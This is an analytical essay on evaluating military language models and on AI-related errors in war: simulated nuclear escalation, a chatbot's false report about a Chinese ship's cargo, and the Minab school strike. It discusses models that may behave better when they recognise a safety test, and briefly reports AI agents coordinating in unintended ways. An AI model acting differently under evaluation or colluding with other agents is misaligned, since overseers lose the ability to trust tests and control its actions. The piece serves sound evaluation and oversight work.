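Because language models are sensitive to wording, a military can test its own model thoroughly and still not know what it will recommend. The officer who uses it will phrase the question differently, mention a deadline or work in another language, and the testers may not know which of these differences matter. An instruction to reason in English, for example, more than doubled the rate of nuclear launches by a model that was already answering in English, which few people would have expected.

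Small tests can also miss rare actions. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear strike in one run out of 1,000. A test of 100 runs would miss this about 90% of the time (0.999^100), and a test of ten runs, the number Elbaum and Panter used for each version, would miss it 99% of the time. A tester needs about 3,000 runs to be fairly sure of seeing it even once. A headquarters that put 10,000 such questions to the model in a year should expect about ten recommendations of a nuclear strike.

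An average score would not reveal a rare nuclear attack. Such an attack scores 60 on the scale that Rivera and colleagues devised, so one in every 1,000 runs would add at most 0.06 to the average. Elbaum and Panter's average was 6.37 before they changed anything, and an increase of 0.06 would be too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation between runs.

Asking a model one question 3,000 times takes little compute, but asking it each of the 9,514 prompts in the nuclear benchmark 3,000 times would produce 28.5 million answers, about 75 times as many as Jensen and colleagues collected from all eight models they tested. Those prompts are also a tiny sample of what a staff might type. If a model behaves well on 9,999 prompts out of 10,000 and always recommends a strike on the remaining one, a tester who tries 1,000 random prompts has a 90% chance of missing it.

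Testers can do better by searching for failures than by sampling at random. They could start with a scenario in which the model responded harmlessly, then add a deadline, tell the model it is about to lose, or change the language. The studies can guide this search even if their percentages mean little. For example, the possibility that a model restrained in an open-ended crisis may strike when it faces a deadline is specific enough for an engineer to test, although the studies don't show how often this would happen in a real headquarters.

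### Objections

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, the nuclear policy experts Panda and Reddie (2026) think people misread these results. War games with people are used to study human judgment, but games between models provide evidence only about models. They are also not surprised that models escalate, given what models learn from. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about accepting defeat or ending a limited nuclear war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it, while officials express their doubts in private, where models can't learn from them. Novels and films probably also make models more likely to escalate.

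One version of this objection is that the Cold War setting led the models to act out a familiar script. Payne replies that all three models read the same descriptions but behaved very differently, and that each kept its own style whichever side it played. This shows that the setting did not dictate the result, but the models could still share a bias learned from the same books. The origin of that bias may not matter much to a military user, since a staff would get the same bad advice whether the model had learned it from Schelling or from a thriller. It matters more for predicting how a model will behave, because a habit learned from stories might not appear when the model is summarising fuel reports.

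Models may also treat the exercise as a game or recognise it as a test. Touchent's prompt describes the exercise as an academic simulation. Touchent chose a game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. A launch in a game may be weak evidence of what a model would do in a real crisis. Touchent replies that the framing is realistic for war games, in which researchers already test models, and that believing the crisis is only a game can't by itself explain why using Japanese makes such a difference. The second point is sound, but the launch rates themselves remain doubtful. A model that suspects a safety test could also behave better than it would in real use, which would bias the results the other way. Researchers could check for these biases by hiding the same decision in a long run of ordinary staff tasks.

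No military has put a language model in charge of a nuclear arsenal, which can seem a decisive objection to these simulations. The researchers accept the point, and Payne writes that nobody proposes doing so. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Like Shanahan, they worry that models will influence which assessments and options reach the people who decide. Drinkall gives the example of Thunderforge, an American project intended to use language models to draft operations plans and suggest courses of action for commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific. Even without control of any weapons, a model used this way could include a nuclear threat among the options that a tired staff has only an hour to narrow down.

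How much that would matter depends on how the staff uses the list, which simulations without people can't show. Jensen and colleagues also warn that a working system may behave differently from the model inside it, because the system has its own instructions, documents and tools. They want each such system tested separately.

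## Errors and near misses in deployed systems

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a chatbot's error led American forces to prepare to board a Chinese ship. Few such cases are public, and much of the evidence comes from unnamed officials.

### The Chinese ship

CNN published the story on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), citing four unnamed sources. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how the report was produced. An analyst at US Special Operations Command gave an AI chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to write this up as a standard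 intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes passages from CNN's article in which all four sources described plans to intercept the ship. Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said that military aircraft were in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and called off the boarding after finding that AI had helped write it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

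CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not say where the ship was going. Schuler's summary does not explain why officials took a second look. A routine check would probably catch the next error too, but if one officer happened to be suspicious, the next error might get through.

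One source said the report "almost started a war". That is possible, but a boarding would not necessarily have led to fighting. In 1993 American intelligence, without using AI, wrongly concluded that the Chinese cargo ship Yinhe was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy followed the ship for weeks, until an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none of the chemicals. China was furious, but there was no fighting. A forced boarding during a war would have been more dangerous than that inspection, and China's navy is far stronger now.

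The Yinhe case also shows that false intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo predates chatbots. Shanahan's 2025 call for staffs to disclose their use of generative AI was a warning about the AI version of this failure. The warning was specific enough to act on, but the proposed rule covered only assessments that support nuclear options, so it might not have applied to a report about boarding a ship. Nobody could have predicted which ship or analyst would be involved, but a headquarters could have tested the chatbot beforehand on manifests whose contents its staff already knew.

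The second use of AI probably helped the error spread. Officers who read a report in the usual format tend to assume that an analyst has weighed the evidence in the usual way. A raw chatbot answer might have made them more suspicious. Schuler adds that the US military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI output. Very few ships carry parts for nuclear weapons, so most reports of such cargo would be false even if the chatbot were quite accurate, for the same reason that most missile alarms are false.

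Officials also had time to check the evidence. A cargo ship travelling at 15 knots covers about 28 kilometres in an hour, so it would rarely escape if they took an extra hour.

The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's requests for comment. In September three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for inspectors general to investigate the case, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). They also wanted to know whether there had been other serious, undisclosed failures. In late October two senior House Democrats requested a closed briefing by 11 November, Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. There still seems to be no public official account confirming or denying CNN's story.

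### Petrov and the Patriot batteries

On the night of 26 September 1983, the Soviet warning system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov later said he had not been certain it was a false alarm. But he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he knew the system was new and unreliable. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds at an unusual angle had caused the false alarm. The system's designers had foreseen this type of error and pointed the satellites towards the edge of the earth, where a missile's flame would show against dark space. That night the precaution failed because of the positions of the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields. An engineer might have been able to calculate the danger in advance, because all of those positions are predictable.

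Petrov's job was to report what he saw, not to launch anything, so a false report could have done harm only if his superiors believed it. In Iraq 20 years later, the people who received the false warning could also fire.

American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, a battery near the Kuwaiti border classified a returning British Tornado as an anti-radar missile. The aircraft's identification signal was not working, and the battery lacked some of its communications equipment, so it could not easily compare its radar picture with other units'. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

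Commanders then told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. In *Army of None*, Paul Scharre describes how this precaution failed on 2 April. A false missile track appeared, and an officer ordered a battery to make its launchers ready. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired without a separate order and killed the pilot of an American F/A-18.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed badly in many training exercises, and it was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem. Three airmen died from a type of failure the military had already seen repeatedly. Nobody could have known in advance which flights the batteries would misidentify, but the Board noted that with so many aircraft passing so many batteries, even very unlikely errors could be expected sometimes.

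### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and cited grounds to believe the strike was an American war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, puts the toll at 175 or more and attributes the strike to an American "targeting error". The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that the US military has not officially acknowledged responsibility, and the Pentagon has not published the results of its inquiry.

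Bloomberg has reported most of what is known about that inquiry, also from unnamed sources. The Russian broadcaster Vesti relayed Bloomberg's June account in *Bloomberg узнало об ошибках США перед ударом по школе в Иране* (Shafirko, 2026). According to that account, an American analyst noticed some years before the war that a supposed military site in Minab had become a school, and recorded the change in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not connected to the official database from which the military chose its targets, so the commanders never received the information.

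If this account is right, an American intelligence analyst had already found the error, so a link between two databases would have helped more than a better forecast.

How much AI contributed is less clear. EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg, says the Maven Smart System recommended the school as a target. David Petraeus, a retired American general and former CIA director, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Both statements can be true, since Maven is a decision-support system. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a later Bloomberg report in which investigators listed outdated intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Of these, Erfan's headline mentions only AI.

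Old data could have misled people just as easily, and had done so before. In 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but had the wrong location for it, and American databases still listed the embassy at its old address. One intelligence officer doubted the target, but the strike went ahead. So the type of failure behind Minab, including the doubts that never reached the right person, had been public knowledge for 27 years. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone developer called Minab a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The Belgrade bombing shows that the danger was familiar before Minab, not only in hindsight.

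AI can make old data more dangerous by leaving less time to check it. American forces struck about 340 targets a day using Maven. In a hypothetical case, if an analyst needed two hours to check a target against recent images and other records, checking 340 would take 680 hours of work a day, or 85 analysts working eight-hour shifts. A staff of 20 would have about 28 minutes for each target. Faster software and staff cuts can therefore both reduce the time available for each check. If one target in 1,000 had become a school, a clinic or a block of flats since it was last checked, a campaign against 13,000 targets would hit 13 such buildings.

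The Yeshiva World reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. The AI could help if it searches unconnected databases for notes like the one about the school, or compares each target with a recent image. If it reads only the official database, it will repeat that database's mistakes and may make people more confident in them.

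### Whether AI helped the United States in Iran

The military scholar John Arquilla argued in the magazine *Noema* in August 2026 that air power aided by AI had failed strategically in the war. The Pentagon's more favourable claims for Maven don't contradict that argument, because they concern the number of targets struck. Finding and destroying targets faster doesn't necessarily make the other government give in, as the United States found when it bombed North Vietnam.

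Even if Arquilla is right about the outcome, AI may not have been the cause. A targeting program does not choose a war's aims, and bombing may have been the wrong way to achieve them with or without software. Isolating AI's effect would require comparing the campaign with a similar one without AI, and earlier air wars differed in too many other ways. The public evidence supports the claim that AI made American targeting faster, but it does not yet show whether AI made targeting more accurate or brought the United States closer to its aims.

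AI could also influence the decision to go to war. In the bargaining model, governments are more likely to fight when they are too confident, and a leader who expects software to bring a quick victory might abandon negotiations too early. There is no good public evidence that this happened with Iran. But according to Wilkinson, the House Democrats' letter cited reports that in December 2025 President Trump spent hours talking to xAI's chatbot Grok and asked how Venezuelans would react to the capture of their president, Nicolás Maduro. American forces captured Maduro the following month. It is unknown whether Grok's answers influenced the decision, and nobody outside the White House can judge without a record of the conversation.

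### What near misses can show

A near miss may mean that the safeguards worked or that they almost failed, and a single case rarely shows which. Suppose that 125 errors enter a system with three checks. In one version of the system, each check independently catches 80% of the errors that reach it. In another, the first check also catches 80%, but the later checkers mostly trust the earlier ones and each catch only 20% of the errors that reach them.

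| Type of checks | Caught first | Caught second | Caught last | Not caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 100 | 20 | 4 | 1 |
| Later checkers trust earlier ones | 100 | 5 | 4 | 16 |

Both systems catch four errors at the last moment, but the second lets 16 times as many errors through as the first. Last-minute catches are the kind most likely to reach the press, yet a journalist who learned of all four could not tell the two systems apart. The number of errors caught at the second check would be much more informative, but errors caught that early seldom become news.

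Officials also keep most near misses secret, and the ones that become public are not a random sample. People who talk to reporters may do so because they oppose the Pentagon's rapid adoption of AI, and an AI error is more newsworthy in 2026 than an ordinary clerical one. Secrecy hides AI failures, but their news value makes them seem more typical than they are. The senators wrote that, according to public reports, AI targeting platforms had "repeatedly generated spurious outputs", but no one can calculate a rate from "repeatedly".

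Even with good data, the choice of denominator for an error rate, meaning the number of times something could have gone wrong, can change the conclusion. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions during the main fighting in 2003, so the Patriot batteries shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flights. But the batteries engaged only nine Iraqi missiles, so two of the 11 targets they shot at, or 18%, were friendly aircraft. The first figure is more useful to a pilot who wants to know the risk of a flight, while an officer deciding whether to believe the system when it proposes a target needs the second.

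Governments have occasionally published counts of this kind. In 1980, Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reported on false alarms in the US missile-warning system. Over 18 months, warning staff had held about 3,700 routine conferences about signals from their sensors, and another 147 to evaluate whether a signal might be a real threat. Outsiders could calculate from these figures that about 4% of the conferences concerned a possible threat, and a later report could have shown whether that share was rising. Nothing comparable seems to be public for AI-assisted intelligence.

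A count of AI's errors would leave out the errors it prevents. If a program correctly recognises that a suspicious ship is carrying pumps for a water plant, nobody boards the ship and there is no incident to report. Before-and-after comparisons can also mislead. Suppose analysts working unaided read 1,000 manifests a month and get 2% wrong, which is 20 errors. With a chatbot they read 10,000 and get 1% wrong, which is 100 errors. Their error rate has halved, but headquarters now receives five times as many false reports. Whether this is an improvement depends on how many dangerous cargoes they find in the extra 9,000 manifests, and on what officers do with a false report.

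The public cases may also be unrepresentative of future failures in military systems. In the cases of the Chinese ship and the school, people relied on a system's output. Programs can also fail together. In August 2026, the evaluator METR reported that AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation the month before had coordinated in ways their developers had not intended.

### What an incident report should record

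Congress has considered one reporting system, though not mainly for errors like these. A Senate bill from October would require companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth $100 million or more to report security incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours, and serious vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour by a model within seven days (Vincent 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Companies can see some things that armed forces cannot. In September, for example, Anthropic disclosed that an actor linked to Iran had used its Claude models to collect data on American naval forces (Schuler).

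The bill would probably not have revealed the error about the Chinese ship, because the analyst was using the chatbot on classified material and the company that made it might never have learned that the answer was wrong. Only the military could have reported the error. Existing rules on records may not be enough either. Wilkinson explains that the US National Archives tells agencies to keep the AI inputs and outputs they rely on for decisions, but lets each agency judge when that applies.

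A useful report on such an error would include the model and its version, the exact question, the documents the model used, and its answer. Investigators could then rerun the question, perhaps hundreds of times, to see whether the error was a rare accident or the model's usual response. The report would also need to state whether each person who later read the answer knew that AI was involved. At Minab, the equivalent question is whether anyone who approved the target knew how old the information was.

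When and where the error was caught is just as important. If an analyst's supervisor finds an error after ten minutes, the checks worked differently than if officials find it with aircraft already in the air. The record should include what made the person look again, because a military can turn a good reason for rechecking into a rule. It should also include whether the other side noticed anything. If Chinese officers saw American aircraft approaching the ship, they may have drawn conclusions about American intentions even though the boarding never took place.

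People will report few of their own mistakes if doing so ends their careers. Since 1976, American aviation has dealt with this through a confidential reporting system run by NASA rather than by the regulator. Pilots and controllers who report an unintentional violation get some protection from penalties. An analyst who caused a false alarm about nuclear weapons would need strong reassurance before reporting the error.

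A random audit can estimate how often errors occur, which voluntary incident reports can't do because nobody knows what share of errors people report. Suppose an agency picks 500 AI-assisted reports at random each year and has experienced analysts check them against the original sources. If they find five serious errors, the error rate is about 1%, and probably between 0.3% and 2.3%. The agency could compare this with the rate from a similar audit of 500 reports written without AI, but it would need to match the reports by difficulty, since analysts may use AI mostly for the easy ones. An audit would also detect some of the benefits that incident reports miss, such as a lower error rate in AI-assisted work.

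Publishing the details could show an enemy which kinds of manifest confuse the software. An agency could publish only yearly totals and give the details to inspectors and congressional committees. Rivals may need to know a little more than the totals. If a boarding party had found harmless cargo, the United States would have had to convince China that the mistake was genuine. In 1999 it failed to convince China that it had bombed the Chinese embassy by accident. A log of the chatbot's answer, made at the time in a form the Americans could not alter afterwards, would be better evidence than an apology, but sharing it would reveal some of the underlying intelligence to China.
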